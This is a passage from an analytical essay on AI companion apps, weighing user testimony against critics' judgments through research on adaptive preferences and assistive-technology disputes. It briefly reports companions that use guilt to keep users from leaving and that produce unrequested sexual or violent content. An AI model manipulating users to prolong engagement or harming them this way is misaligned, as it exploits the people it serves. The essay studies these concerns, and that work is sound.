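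The signs came from a model by the psychologist Mark Griffiths: the activity dominates a person's life, changes their mood, has to increase over time, causes distress when it stops, conflicts with other parts of life, and resumes after attempts to quit. Mood change was the most common sign, appearing in 38% of exchanges with an AI romantic partner. Disruption of daily life was more common when the AI acted as a coach (25%) or guardian (19%). If that is right, a rule against romance would miss many of the people whose daily lives are disrupted most.

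However, *Frictionless Love* applies its labels broadly. One person wrote that they had sent their AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and were now blushing and "completely distracted at work". The paper counts this as two signs of addiction, but the same post about a human boyfriend would suggest that the writer was in love. People also drink tea or call a sister to change their mood. Griffiths calls something an addiction only when all six components are present, whereas the paper's percentages count each sign separately. The paper also relabels his third component, a growing need for more, as attachment to the chatbot, although a person can be attached to something without needing more and more of it.

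The percentages describe exchanges that someone chose to post about, so they can't be used to estimate how many users are addicted. About 62% of the posts came from the Replika community, and the researchers took only fairly popular posts from the Character.AI community. At most one post in thirty yielded a usable exchange. In a check of 40 exchanges, the language model's addiction labels were 80% accurate against human annotators' labels, but the annotators also saw only the text. Agarwal and colleagues say the signs are inferences from people's stories, not diagnoses.

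The posts are also users' testimony. The model extracted 11,245 statements of benefit and 10,852 of harm from the same exchanges. A critic who believes the posts about harm but attributes the posts about benefit to attachment needs a reason to treat them differently. Some posts provide one. A member of one community wrote of feeling anxious when away from an AI boyfriend and bad when chatting with him, "because they're fake". This person keeps returning to something they don't approve of, which is a better sign of compulsion than blushing.

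### Preferences that adapt to poor options

People who have little else could approve of a companion even if it has no manipulative features. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour to discuss what he called adaptive preferences. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, and he doesn't notice why. Someone whose friends have all moved away might similarly decide that friends are overrated and an AI is better company.

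Elster did not consider every adjustment to circumstances suspect. He distinguished the fox from a person who deliberately learns to want what is possible. A widower who knows he would rather have his wife back, and decides to make the best of his evenings with an AI, is not fooling himself. Elster also treated manipulation and addiction as separate from adaptive preferences. Someone can have an adaptive preference for a companion that never manipulates them, and a company can manipulate someone who has plenty of friends.

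The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum used the idea to criticize governments that judge policies by how satisfied people are. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks at a kiln for years. Only men there could move up to better-paid work, but Jayamma did not see this as wrong. Nussbaum argues that her acceptance doesn't make the arrangement fair. She therefore judges people's situations by a list of things they should be able to do, including forming ties with other people.

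Nussbaum's standard is whether a person is able to do something, not whether they do it. She compares a person who fasts with one who starves. Both go hungry, but only the first could eat. On this view, an adult who could have human friends but prefers an AI is not deprived. OpenAI's rule "Respect real-world ties" protects the "capacity or desire" for human interaction. Nussbaum's argument supports protecting the capacity much more clearly than the desire.

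The idea also gives little support to a ban, which would take away a substitute without making what people have given up on any easier to get. A housebound woman who has talked herself out of wanting visitors might change her mind if someone offered to visit, but removing her AI companion would only leave her with less.

### The disability reply

Many disabled people say they live well, and some philosophers and doctors have explained this as adaptation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who is disabled, objected in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and again in *The Minority Body* (2016). She argues that everybody's preferences adapt to their circumstances, so adaptation alone can't discredit a preference. A preference is suspect only if there is independent reason to think the circumstances are bad. Whether disability is bad is the point in dispute, so someone who assumes that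 it is in order to dismiss disabled people's testimony is arguing in a circle. The same reasoning would let someone dismiss gay people who are glad to be gay in a society that makes their lives harder.

Dismissing a disabled person's word in this way is also a testimonial injustice. The same objection applies to critics of AI companions who say that users have merely adapted to a poor substitute for friendship. They need evidence that the substitute is poor, other than the fact that users like it.

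Barnes's argument applies only partly to companion users, because companies design companion apps, earn money from them and can change them overnight to make them more appealing, none of which is true of a disability. Evidence that an app uses guilt to keep people talking is an independent reason to be careful with what its users say about the app, but not to doubt what a disabled user says about her disability or how tiring she finds phone calls.

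Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about development aid, tried to keep the idea of adaptive preferences without the contempt for people who have them. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she reserves the criticism for preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under conditions bad for flourishing, and that the person would probably change if she had better conditions and a chance to think them over. The third requirement means that a critic can be proved wrong, because the person may get better conditions, think it over and still disagree.

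Khader also rejects the assumption that people with such preferences can't make their own decisions. She treats an outsider's suspicion as a reason to talk with the person, and the outsider may learn that nothing needed correcting. Often the person has made a sensible trade-off. A woman who talks to an AI every evening because the last bus leaves at six still wants human company, and a later bus would help her find it.

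### Tests that could detect distortion

Researchers can check whether a companion distorts its users' judgment without assuming that those users are foolish. Four tests are worth comparing because each can detect something the others miss.

One test is whether the user would endorse the relationship on reflection. Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to stop smoking. A smoker who is happy to smoke has no such conflict. An interviewer could tell a companion user how many hours they spent on the app last month and how the company earns money, then ask whether they approve. This should happen away from the companion, since the woman who had come to rely on her AI boyfriend's opinion might well ask him. The test can detect conflict within a person, but not a slow harm that the person can't notice.

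*Does the user's view survive a break?* Someone who thinks human company is worthless only because an AI is always available might change their mind after a month without the AI. Researchers paid ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks, and the users gave mixed accounts of how the break affected their social lives. Timing matters because in the first few days a heavy user may value the companion more simply because they miss it. Missing it doesn't prove distortion, since people also miss good friends. Researchers should ask whether the person thinks life was better with the companion, and only people who agree to a break should take one.

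*Do former users agree?* Former users know the product and no longer have any reason to defend it. But people who disliked it are more likely to have left, so a sample of former users is biased against it, while a sample of current users is biased in its favor. Some former users may also describe the relationship as worse than it was because they are embarrassed. Their reasons for leaving matter too. The woman who deleted Replika after her exam no longer needed the support, which is some evidence in its favor.

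Researchers can test whether a user could leave easily by examining the product, without doubting anything the user says. They can send 200 goodbyes, as De Freitas and colleagues did, and count the replies that make leaving harder. But some obstacles don't come from messages. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the AI after the user was gone and could not find an answer. They also mention a kinder design from the 1990s, in which some Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized digital pets, grew up, found a partner and moved away without dying.

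Ease of leaving is the best test for regulators to use, because it puts the burden on the company and leaves contented users alone. The other three are better suited to research with volunteers. Nobody has to pass a test of reflection before getting married, and a company should not demand one from an adult who wants an AI partner. But if a man knows how the app makes money, takes a month off, returns with the same opinion and can cancel in two clicks, critics who still call his judgment distorted should be able to say what evidence would change their minds.

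### Anthropic's guidance on reliance

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's instructions to its model, tells Claude not to encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. It says that acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, relying on Claude for a piece of code can be acceptable, because the person may not want to learn to write it. It may not be acceptable if the person has said they want to improve their skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for them.

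Anthropic says Claude may provide emotional support, but should also show that it wants the person to have other good places to turn for help. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because they benefit and not out of compulsion. Such a friend would not invent reasons to keep talking whenever someone wanted to leave. Anthropic also warns against paternalism and moralizing, which it says people often find disrespectful.

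OpenAI's rule on real-world ties concerns how a relationship affects the user's ties with others. Anthropic's guidance gives more weight to the user's own standards, so a forty-year-old who has thought about emotional dependence and still wants it has a better argument under Anthropic's approach. But the guidance is not neutral, because Anthropic presents emotional support directly after the cases in which dependence may be against someone's interest, and seems to presume that people who lean on Claude would, on reflection, want other support as well. That is probably true of most people but could be wrong for a particular user.

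The word "would" also requires Claude to predict, often from a few messages, what users who haven't reflected would think if they did. A poor prediction could lead it to nag a contented user or to indulge someone who already regrets the habit. In doubtful cases, Claude could ask the user instead of predicting. Anthropic also concedes, on the web page that introduces *Claude's Constitution*, that Claude's behavior might not always match the document's ideals.

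### Distorted judgment among critics

Critics also form their judgments under conditions that can mislead them. Clinicians mainly see bad cases, and researchers who look for harm will mostly find harm. Knox and colleagues drew their list of harmful traits partly from science fiction and included any trait they found plausibly harmful. That is a reasonable way to decide what to study, but a long list of possible harms can make readers think those harms are common.

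Stigma makes the problem worse. Chen and Hiniker suspect it affected who volunteered for their interviews and what people were willing to tell them. If contented users keep quiet because they expect ridicule, critics will hear mainly from people in distress or angry at a company, and may conclude that contented users are rare. Disgust can also mislead critics, since someone who finds the idea of an AI boyfriend pathetic will easily read a cheerful post as a symptom.

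Researchers could check their own judgment with fairly little effort. In the study of goodbyes, two of the researchers decided which replies were manipulative and agreed almost perfectly, but they may have agreed because they shared an assumption. They could have mixed in replies from goodbyes between human friends, removed the names and asked outsiders to classify them all. If the outsiders had also marked a third of the friends' replies as manipulative, the 37.4% would have been much weaker evidence against companions.

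## What happened when users and professionals disagreed over assistive technology

Both users and critics of AI companions may misjudge them, users because they are attached to the product and critics because they dislike it. Disabled people and professionals have disagreed about assistive technology for decades, and later evidence sometimes showed who was right. Those disputes therefore offer some evidence of how far to trust users and critics.

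### Devices that people stopped using

A clinician usually judges a walker by how a patient moves with it in the clinic, but the patient has to use it at home, where the hallway may be narrow and the neighbors may stare. In *Predictors of Assistive Technology Abandonment* (1993), Phillips and Zhao surveyed 227 adults with various disabilities about how they had chosen, obtained and used their assistive devices. The respondents had completely abandoned 29.3% of the devices. They gave up mobility aids more often than other devices, and they were most likely to abandon a device in the first year or after five years.

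People were more likely to abandon a device if nobody had considered their opinion when selecting it, if they had obtained it easily, if it performed poorly, or if their needs or priorities had changed. When needs change, abandonment often doesn't mean that anyone chose badly, since someone who recovers enough to walk unaided no longer needs a cane. Devices that were easy to obtain may have been abandoned more often because people think harder about a device they have to wait for.

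The survey can't show that asking users would have kept the devices in use, because people who dislike a wheelchair may be more likely to remember that nobody asked them about it. However, a small Italian study had similar results. For *The use and non-use of assistive technology in Italy* (2011), Federici and Borsci interviewed 104 people who had received devices from public health services at least a year earlier. They found 25% non-use, which was associated with low satisfaction and with what users saw as shortcomings in how the services had assigned the devices.

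Borg, Larsson and colleagues (2012), in *User involvement in service delivery predicts outcomes of assistive technology use*, interviewed 136 hearing aid users and 149 wheelchair users in Bangladesh. About 60% of the wheelchair users said someone had asked what type they wanted, where they would use it or what they would use it for. The table shows the differences between these users and those who weren't asked, and between people who received training and those who didn't. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of a good outcome were twice as high.

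| Outcome that wheelchair users reported | Odds ratio for being asked about preferences | Odds ratio for receiving training |
|---|---|---|
| Less remaining difficulty moving around | 3.06 | 2.62 |
| Larger improvement in quality of life | 2.19 | 2.94 |
| High satisfaction | 1.37 (could be chance) | 5.03 |
| Longer daily use | 0.92 (could be chance) | 0.86 (could be chance) |

Wheelchair users who had been consulted tended to have a better quality of life, but they did not tend to use their wheelchairs for more hours. Satisfaction was more strongly linked to training, which professionals usually provide. Borg and colleagues interviewed only people who were still using a device, so the table excludes those who had given theirs up.

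Better professional judgment may prevent some abandonment too. *An interdisciplinary approach to evaluating the need for assistive technology* (Verza, Carvalho and colleagues, 2006) covers 54 people with multiple sclerosis at an Italian rehabilitation center. Before 2000, a physician prescribed equipment on a physical therapist's recommendation. From 2000, an occupational therapist and a psychologist joined them, and the team assessed each patient by a standard procedure. Patients abandoned 37.3% of the 67 devices prescribed before the change and 9.5% of the 84 prescribed after it. They may have had less time to abandon the newer devices, but most abandonment happened within a year, so this probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

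Research on the subject is thin and rather old. *From abandonment to adoption* (Barak Ventura, Hamilton-Fletcher and Rizzo, 2026) still cites the 1993 figure for devices in general and found very little evidence about apps. More is known about hearing aids. *Factors Impacting the Use or Rejection of Hearing Aids* (Marcos-Alonso, Almeida-Ayerve and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 studies covering 12,696 people and found that a lack of perceived benefit was among the most common reasons for rejection. Wearers know whether a hearing aid has made family dinners easier, which an audiologist's measurement of amplification doesn't show.

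Continued use does not prove that a device suits someone, either. For *Minor Resistance* (2025), Hsueh, Van Dusen and colleagues spent eight months at a Seattle nonprofit that helps mostly low-income immigrant and minority families obtain devices. They point out that some people keep using a poor device because an institution leaves them no alternative, while others have good reasons to leave a working one unused. For example, most communication devices assume that the user speaks English, but many of these families speak little English at home.

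### Cochlear implants

A cochlear implant converts sound into electrical signals and sends them to the auditory nerve through electrodes in the inner ear. The recipient then needs long training to make sense of the signals. In June 1990 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an implant for children aged 2 to 17, based on the manufacturer's data on 200 children.

The National Association of the Deaf's *Cochlear Implants in Children* (1991) condemned the FDA's decision to approve the implants for children. The association said there was no evidence that children who became deaf early would learn English any better with an implant than with hearing aids or no device. It complained that the FDA had formally consulted surgeons, speech scientists, manufacturers and parents, but no organizations of deaf people. It also argued that deaf people are a linguistic minority, and that society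 should not alter a child's body to move the child into the majority.

In *Ethics for the Pediatrician*, Lantos traces some of the anger over cochlear implants to the early twentieth century, when many schools for the deaf banned signing and made children lip-read, although only about a third of English sounds are visible on the lips. Many deaf people saw the implant as another attempt to replace sign language with speech.

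The association was largely right about the evidence available in 1991. Karen Kirk, who studied implants, called the early results "really very modest" at a meeting transcribed in the CDC's *Early Hearing Detection and Intervention Ad Hoc Group* (2001). Children could pick up the rhythm of speech and some vowels but understood little by listening alone.

The technology then improved, and surgeons began operating on much younger children. *Predictors of Rehabilitation Outcomes Following Pediatric Cochlear Implantation* (2026) describes a consensus in favor of implanting children with severe to profound deafness in both ears before 12 months. Children who receive implants this early have the best chance of developing spoken language close to that of hearing children. The brain adapts to sound most readily in roughly the first three and a half years, and much less readily after age seven.

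This evidence counts heavily against the advice many members of the Deaf community had given parents, which was to wait until their child was a teenager and could choose (*Cochlear implantation in the world's largest medical device market*, 2013). Waiting left the decision to the child, but by the teenage years an implant offered much less benefit.

Results still vary a good deal. *Teenagers and Young Adults with Cochlear Implants* (2025) followed up 50 people who had received implants before age two and a half, and all but one communicated in spoken language. But 59 other eligible people did not take part, and the participants had highly educated parents and had attended mainstream schools. Lantos, writing about a broader group, says implanted children more often continue to need special help or sign language.

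In 2000 the association replaced its statement with one that respected parents' right to choose an implant. The association called the implant a tool, not a cure, and still insisted that doctors were "not experts regarding the inner lives of deaf children and adults". Lantos credits the change partly to follow-up studies. He also quotes I. King Jordan, a former president of Gallaudet University, which serves deaf students. Jordan attributed the change to bad publicity and criticism from doctors and moderates in the deaf community.

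The main argument today is about whether children with implants should also learn to sign. Humphries and colleagues argued in *Language acquisition for deaf children* (2012) that the worst harm comes from professionals who tell families to keep these children away from sign language. If the implant works poorly, a child can reach age five without being fluent in any language. *Education and health of children with hearing loss* (2019) adds that learning to sign later can't fully repair the damage. The National Association of the Deaf's *Implications of Language Deprivation* cites an estimate that language deprivation may affect as many as 70% of deaf children.

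Many professionals have worried that signing would slow children's speech development. *Early Sign Language Exposure and Cochlear Implantation Benefits* (2017), by Ann Geers and colleagues, gave them some support. It followed 97 children with implants. More than 70% of those whose families never signed reached age-appropriate spoken language, compared with 39% of those whose families signed for three years or more. But parents have more reason to keep signing if their children struggle to speak, so poor speech may have led to longer signing. *Impact of ASL Exposure on Spoken Phonemic Discrimination in Adult CI Users* (2024) instead suggests that some recipients do poorly because they had no accessible language before their implant.

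While this remains unsettled, there is a strong reason to offer both speech and sign. A child who learns neither may never catch up, whereas parents who learn to sign and turn out not to need it lose time and effort.

Better evidence for implants does not justify forcing them on families. *Hearing Parents' Voices* (2021) argues that implants appear to be in the interest of profoundly deaf children, but that compulsory surgery could harm some of them because success depends on the commitment of the children and their caregivers. The dispute has always been about children. The Canadian Association of the Deaf does not object to adults choosing implants and is concerned only about their use in young children.

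### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a helper called a facilitator supports a nonspeaking person's hand, arm or shoulder while the person points to letters. Rosemary Crossley first used it in Australia in the 1970s with young people who had cerebral palsy. It spread widely in the early 1990s, when it seemed to show that people with severe disabilities could write fluently. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* describes a girl who used it to ask to leave an institution, and a court let her leave. In the United States, some messages contained accusations of sexual abuse.

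Many facilitators believed they were giving a voice to people experts had given up on. Skeptics suspected that the facilitators were choosing the letters without realizing it, much as people move the pointer on a Ouija board.

Ordinary sessions could not show who was typing. If a man and his facilitator both know he had soup for lunch, "soup" is the expected answer whoever is typing. A tester has to ask about something that only one of them knows. In a case involving abuse allegations in Maine, the speech pathologist Howard Shane showed a teenage girl a key and showed her facilitator, Janyce Boynton, a cup. The typed answer was "cup". Boynton gave up the method and later campaigned against it.

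*An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication* (1993), by Douglas Wheeler and colleagues, reports a larger test with 12 autistic people and nine facilitators in New York. Sometimes both partners saw the same picture, sometimes different ones, and sometimes the facilitator saw none. The pairs named the disabled person's picture correctly only when the facilitator had seen it too. When the pictures differed, they often typed the name of the facilitator's picture.

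Supporters object that the stress of a test may keep anxious people from finding a word. Stress could explain a blank or a wrong answer, but not how someone typed the name of a picture that only the facilitator had seen. In 2018 the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, the main professional body in the field, called the technique discredited and recommended against using it.

The method still has defenders. *Perspective* (2022) emphasizes that facilitators originally meant to withdraw their support as the person became more skilled. Typing without help or cues would be good evidence of authorship. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* (2023) reports traces of both the user's and the facilitator's style in the messages, but concedes that this can't show who supplied the content. A facilitator might also write differently for each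 person, as a novelist does for each character.

The tests examined whether the disabled person or the facilitator had written the messages, so this case does not prove that disabled people's testimony is unreliable. If a facilitator had composed an accusation of abuse, the disabled person had said nothing about abuse, and people who believed the message were listening to the facilitator. The testers took the disabled person more seriously because they tried to find out what that person knew.

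Someone who writes a post about an AI companion is the author of that post, even if a critic doubts the person's judgment. If the companion drafted the person's letter to a regulator, the letter's authorship could be uncertain. An official could check by speaking to the person with the companion switched off.

### A robot seal in dementia care

PARO is a Japanese robot covered in white fur and shaped like a baby seal. It moves and makes sounds in response to touch and voices, and care homes use it to calm and cheer people with dementia.

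Robert and Linda Sparrow objected to such robots in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006). They argued that a robot can't meet a person's social and emotional needs, and that care homes under financial pressure would use robots to reduce human contact. They also thought it wrong in itself to replace real company with an imitation. Robert Sparrow had argued earlier that people must deceive themselves about what a robot pet is to benefit much from it.

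Amanda and Noel Sharkey shared some of these concerns in *Granny and the Robots* (2012). They worried about deception and about treating an old person like a child with a doll. But they thought robots could improve older people's lives, and they wanted care providers to weigh the benefits against the ethical problems.

Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) ran the largest trial of PARO, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned each home to PARO, to the same seal with its robotic functions turned off, or to usual care. Residents in the seal groups had 15-minute sessions three times a week for ten weeks. In video recordings, residents looked at and talked with the working seal more than the switched-off one. Those with the working seal also showed more pleasure and less agitation than those receiving usual care. But scores on a standard agitation questionnaire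 did not differ between the groups, and in a later cost analysis, the switched-off seal was slightly better value for reducing agitation.

In a smaller New Zealand trial by Hayley Robinson and colleagues (2013), with 40 care-home residents, loneliness fell among those who spent time with PARO compared with those who did not. Neither trial answers the Sparrows' moral objection, because the Sparrows could accept that residents were happier and still say the happiness rested on a deception.

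Whether a robot deceives people is partly a factual question that researchers can investigate by asking them. Lillian Hung and colleagues (2021) interviewed and filmed ten people with dementia who spent time with PARO in a Canadian hospital. Participants compared it to a buddy and said it made them happy and gave people something to talk about. Someone can call a robot a buddy without believing it is alive, as adults do with a favorite car. But the answers of ten willing patients don't show how people with more advanced dementia see PARO, since they may be unable to keep in mind that it isn't alive.

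Users and designers also disagreed about which animal a robot should be. PARO's designer chose a seal partly because few people know how a real one behaves, so users would not notice the robot's failings. In 2019 Hannah Bradwell and colleagues showed several robot animals to 17 older people in supported housing and 18 roboticists. The older people tended to prefer familiar pets, especially a robot cat and dog that were much cheaper than PARO, while the roboticists were keener on unfamiliar animals. The designer had a sensible theory about what users would like, but asking them was an easy way to test it.

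The Sparrows ended by proposing that older people take part in deliberations about robots in their care. They objected to robots as a substitute for company, and that objection was compatible with listening to the people who would receive them.

### Location tracking in dementia care

A GPS device can help a family find a relative with dementia who has got lost. Critics worry that it treats a sick person like an offender wearing an electronic tag. Families often see it as a way to avoid a much worse outcome.

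In *Balancing Rights and Risks* (2007), Louise Robinson and colleagues asked people with dementia, relatives and professionals in England about wandering, and found a conflict between preventing harm and respecting a person's independence. In a project published in 2009, Robinson's team designed aids with people who had dementia and their carers. Participants wanted two-way communication, so that the person who was out could also reach someone. A family that thinks only about safety might buy a tracker that lets them find their father but doesn't let him call them.

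Evidence on outcomes is weak. A 2007 Cochrane review of ways to manage wandering at home found no randomized trials that qualified. Tone Øderud and colleagues (2015) followed 208 Norwegians with dementia who used GPS, and concluded that it made people safer and helped them keep going outdoors. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show how much of this the GPS had caused.

A location tracker's effect on freedom depends on what it replaces. It gives more freedom to a woman whose family would otherwise lock the front door. If a man already walks safely to the shop each morning, the tracker may only let his son watch him. A general vote for or against tracking would not reflect how it changes each person's freedom, which matters most to both of them. Someone in the early stages of dementia can also say in advance when others may check their location.

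A legal right to influence care may not settle how much say a person has. Norway has laws to strengthen the influence of people who receive care services, but *'They just came with the medication dispenser'*, a paper about technology in home care, calls user involvement a vague concept that covers many approaches. It could mean letting a person decide whether to wear a tracker, or only which wrist to wear it on.

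### What users and professionals got right

Looking at which questions users and professionals each answered well is more useful than counting how often each side won. People tend to remember disputes in which somebody was badly wrong, so a count would prove little.

Users were good judges of whether a device fitted into their daily lives, and they noticed outcomes that professionals had neglected. The National Association of the Deaf knew what it is like to grow up deaf, so it asked about children's language, education and friendships when the manufacturer was reporting on their hearing. A trial of AI companions that measured only loneliness could likewise miss outcomes that users would notice.

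Professionals did better than users when the answer required a comparison that no individual could make. A deaf adult who is happy signing can't tell how well they would have spoken if they had received a cochlear implant at ten months old. Similarly, someone who has used an AI companion for the past year can't tell how that year would have gone without it.

But professionals made mistakes too. Facilitators included teachers and therapists, and some academics supported them. Shane and Wheeler found the problem with tests that could have proved either side wrong. The FDA's experts approved implants for children before anyone knew much about the long-term results. Rule-makers should therefore care more about how an expert reached a conclusion than about the expert's title.

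A judgment can also become outdated. The association was justified in doubting implants for young children in 1991, but the same doubts about their effect on speech would be much harder to defend today. A company that restricts a companion feature because the evidence is uncertain should say what findings would lead it to relax the rule and when it will review the rule.

Even perfect evidence would not settle some disagreements. Two people could accept every result about PARO and still disagree about whether comfort from a machine is a poor substitute for company or a harmless pleasure. Likewise, no language test can determine how much a shrinking Deaf community should matter in a parent's decision. Users don't have special authority on such questions either when the decision is about somebody else.

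### Limits of the comparison with AI companions

When someone abandons a wheelchair, that is a fairly good sign that it didn't meet their needs, because a wheelchair doesn't pressure its owner to keep using it. Some companion apps respond to a goodbye by appealing to the user's guilt or curiosity, so a low rate of abandonment is weaker evidence that they serve users well.

A robot seal is also much simpler than a companion that talks. PARO can't praise someone's bad decisions, encourage a delusion or advise a teenager to keep a secret from his parents. The residents in Moyle's study spent 45 minutes a week with it, while a heavy user may spend hours every night alone with an AI companion. The PARO trials show that people can enjoy a machine's company, but they didn't test whether talking with one is safe.

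The disputes about children and people with dementia also don't apply easily to competent adults. An infant can't consent to an implant, so someone else must decide, but that gives critics no reason to decide for an adult who wants an AI partner.

Physical devices can lose support as well. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022) that more than 350 people had received retinal implants from Second Sight, which later stopped supporting the devices. Software is even easier to withdraw. As Barak Ventura and colleagues note, Microsoft discontinued Soundscape, a navigation app for blind people, despite strong support from its users. Microsoft released the code, and volunteers have kept a version running. The #keep4o movement wants something similar for GPT-4o, but a large language model costs more to run than a navigation app and is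 much more likely to harm someone by what it says.

A company can also change a companion without withdrawing it. In *Employment-Related Assistive Technology Needs in Autistic Adults* (2025), a survey of 501 people, some had given up a tool because of updates. One said the updates had made it "less user-friendly for my needs". A companion's personality can change for millions of people overnight, and users may not know whether the company changed the model or only its instructions.

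Wheelchair research from 1993 is still useful because homes still have narrow hallways, but an AI companion tested in spring may no longer exist in the same form by autumn. Researchers would need the company to keep the tested version unchanged until the trial ended and to record later changes. After each major update, the company could repeat quick checks, such as how the companion responds to goodbyes. It could also ask long-term users what had become better or worse, since they may notice changes that its tests were not designed to detect.

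## Who can speak for users, and who counts as an expert?

A company that consults long-term users or experts about an update has to choose which ones to ask, and that choice can determine the answer. An OpenAI manager who wanted ChatGPT to be more affectionate could find contented users and sympathetic psychologists, while a colleague who wanted it to be less affectionate could find people who regret using it for companionship and psychologists who warn against doing so.

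### Disagreement among users

*Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about AI romance, sorted posts by topic. Some posts from the Character.AI forum were about happy relationships, and others were about addiction. One writer was delighted to be wearing red to match a "Replika husband", and another wondered whether using Character.AI to feel good about themselves meant they were addicted.

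In November 2025, Eom, Renner and Chinn interviewed 20 adult users of AI companions for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), asking what harms they had noticed and whom they blamed. The participants, who were unpaid, came from eight Reddit forums about AI companionship and had used AI companions for four months to five years. Two researchers grouped the answers into themes. They treated what people said about their own lives as authoritative and did not try to verify it.

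Participants most often reported sexual or violent content they had not asked for. One used a companion on the app Nomi.AI to work through emotions, until it began expressing a sexual fetish that no instruction could stop. The participant deleted it after two or three weeks. Another had nightmares after a companion brought up sexual violence. Some participants said the safety measures had hurt them. One, who had filed a disability discrimination complaint against OpenAI, said a switch to a safety response left them feeling "stigmatized just for having a feeling". Participants also worried about dependence, and a self-described advocate for AI wanted researchers to study addiction as a separate harm.

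Participants mostly blamed the companies. A Replika moderator suggested to one participant that they had probably tried to bypass the app's restrictions. That participant suspected that company leaders' talk of protecting companion users was a cover for cutting costs.

They agreed much less about rules. Two supported age limits, though one of them objected to the firm OpenAI planned to use to check ages. A therapist who worked with teenagers expected them to get around any check. Another participant accepted intervention over suicide or pedophilia, but not safeguards that "neuter the personality of the AI".

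Twenty people from friendly forums can't show how common any of these views are, and Eom and colleagues started from theories that predict platforms will shift blame onto users. But even this small, committed group disagreed too much for anyone in it to have truthfully told OpenAI what users as a whole want.

### People the campaigns leave out

The #keep4o movement attracted people who wanted GPT-4o back, so Lai's study of its hashtag could not include anyone else. Eom and colleagues also say that their sample does not include people who quit after recognizing harm.

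People who quit AI companions don't all have the same complaint. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarizes a post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion during more than a year of isolation and stress. The user left after an update made the companion colder, and grieved for it. A critic could cite this person as a case of dependence, while the #keep4o movement could cite them as a victim of a careless update.

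Other users want to stop and can't. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) examined Reddit posts that rated ways of quitting. Of 28 posts about just stopping or cutting down, 13 called it helpful and 15 unhelpful. People who are trying to quit have an interest in how easy an app is to leave, an issue that contented users may never think to raise.

Minors rarely appear in campaigns, but some write online about their use of AI companions. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 318 posts from the Character.AI forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. The teenagers described lost sleep, worse grades and strained relationships. Some cut back when they noticed the harm or when life offline improved, and others left because new restrictions frustrated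 them. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict" and "quit", so the sample can't be used to estimate how many teenagers struggle.

Bereaved families speak partly for themselves and partly for the person who died. Garcia, Chua and Brah's *LLMs and mental health* (2025) reports that Adam Raine's parents demanded that OpenAI either guarantee ChatGPT's safety or withdraw GPT-4o at once. The #keep4o movement wanted nearly the opposite. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a 29-year-old woman whose mother wrote publicly that her daughter had asked ChatGPT for help with a suicide note. ChatGPT did not encourage her to die, but it also did not alert anyone, as a therapist would have had to do. Few of the GPT-4o users in Duchesne and Xu's second survey would have accepted escalation to a human.

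Stigma also affects who speaks. A participant in Eom and colleagues' study posted a screenshot of a chat with her companion and deleted it within two hours because of harassment. She has since received death threats. Only users willing to put up with this remain visible. A user harmed by a companion would also have to admit to having loved a chatbot before describing the harm.

### Adults judging young people's chats

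In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) had adults judge real conversations. Eleven people aged 13 to 21 donated 253 logs of their Character.AI chats, and the researchers picked eight excerpts. In the main study, eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology reviewed up to four excerpts each and explained what worried them.

Parents tended to call a chat high-risk as soon as it mentioned suicide or included flirting, whereas experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm. So parents wanted notifications about subjects such as sex, drugs and bullying, while experts preferred to alert adults only in a crisis. Twelve participants were willing to accept romantic chats under conditions such as age-appropriate content, and six thought them wrong for anyone under 18.

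Some of the disagreement had little to do with expertise. One mother disliked a role-play that resembled cheating because she had tried to teach her children the value of commitment. A psychologist could tell her whether such stories change how teenagers behave, but not how much commitment should matter to her family.

Yu and colleagues also set a fairly low bar for expertise. They recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and accepted anyone with a relevant degree or work experience. They counted parents who met this standard as experts, so some experts may also have been judging as parents.

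One participant said that to assess a chat, "we need to know what are the youth wanting" from it. The young people who donated the chats could have answered that, but the researchers asked only adults. Parents have legal authority over young children that no critic has over an adult, but a 16-year-old may still know whether a scene was a joke, and some donors may already have been adults.

### Who sat on OpenAI's council

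OpenAI chose the members of its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists the original eight members. David Bickham studies young people's use of social media, Mathilde Cerioli studies AI and child development, and Munmun De Choudhury is a computing professor who works on mental health. Robert Ross began as a pediatrician and later led a health foundation. The other four were David Mohr, Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford.

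This group is reasonable for questions about children and screens. It is less obviously suited to questions about adults who depend on a companion, although most of the people on Claypool's list of suicides were adults. OpenAI did not introduce any of its members as a companion user or as a representative of an organization run by disabled people.

The council drew the most criticism for leaving out suicide prevention. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) reports that no member specialized in it, although more than forty experts had urged OpenAI a month earlier to involve such specialists. OpenAI could point to the psychiatrists and crisis intervention workers in its physician network, but that network mainly helps with how ChatGPT behaves and tests its replies, while the council was supposed to help define what a healthy interaction is. The council still raised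 the subject of suicide when it objected to adult mode.

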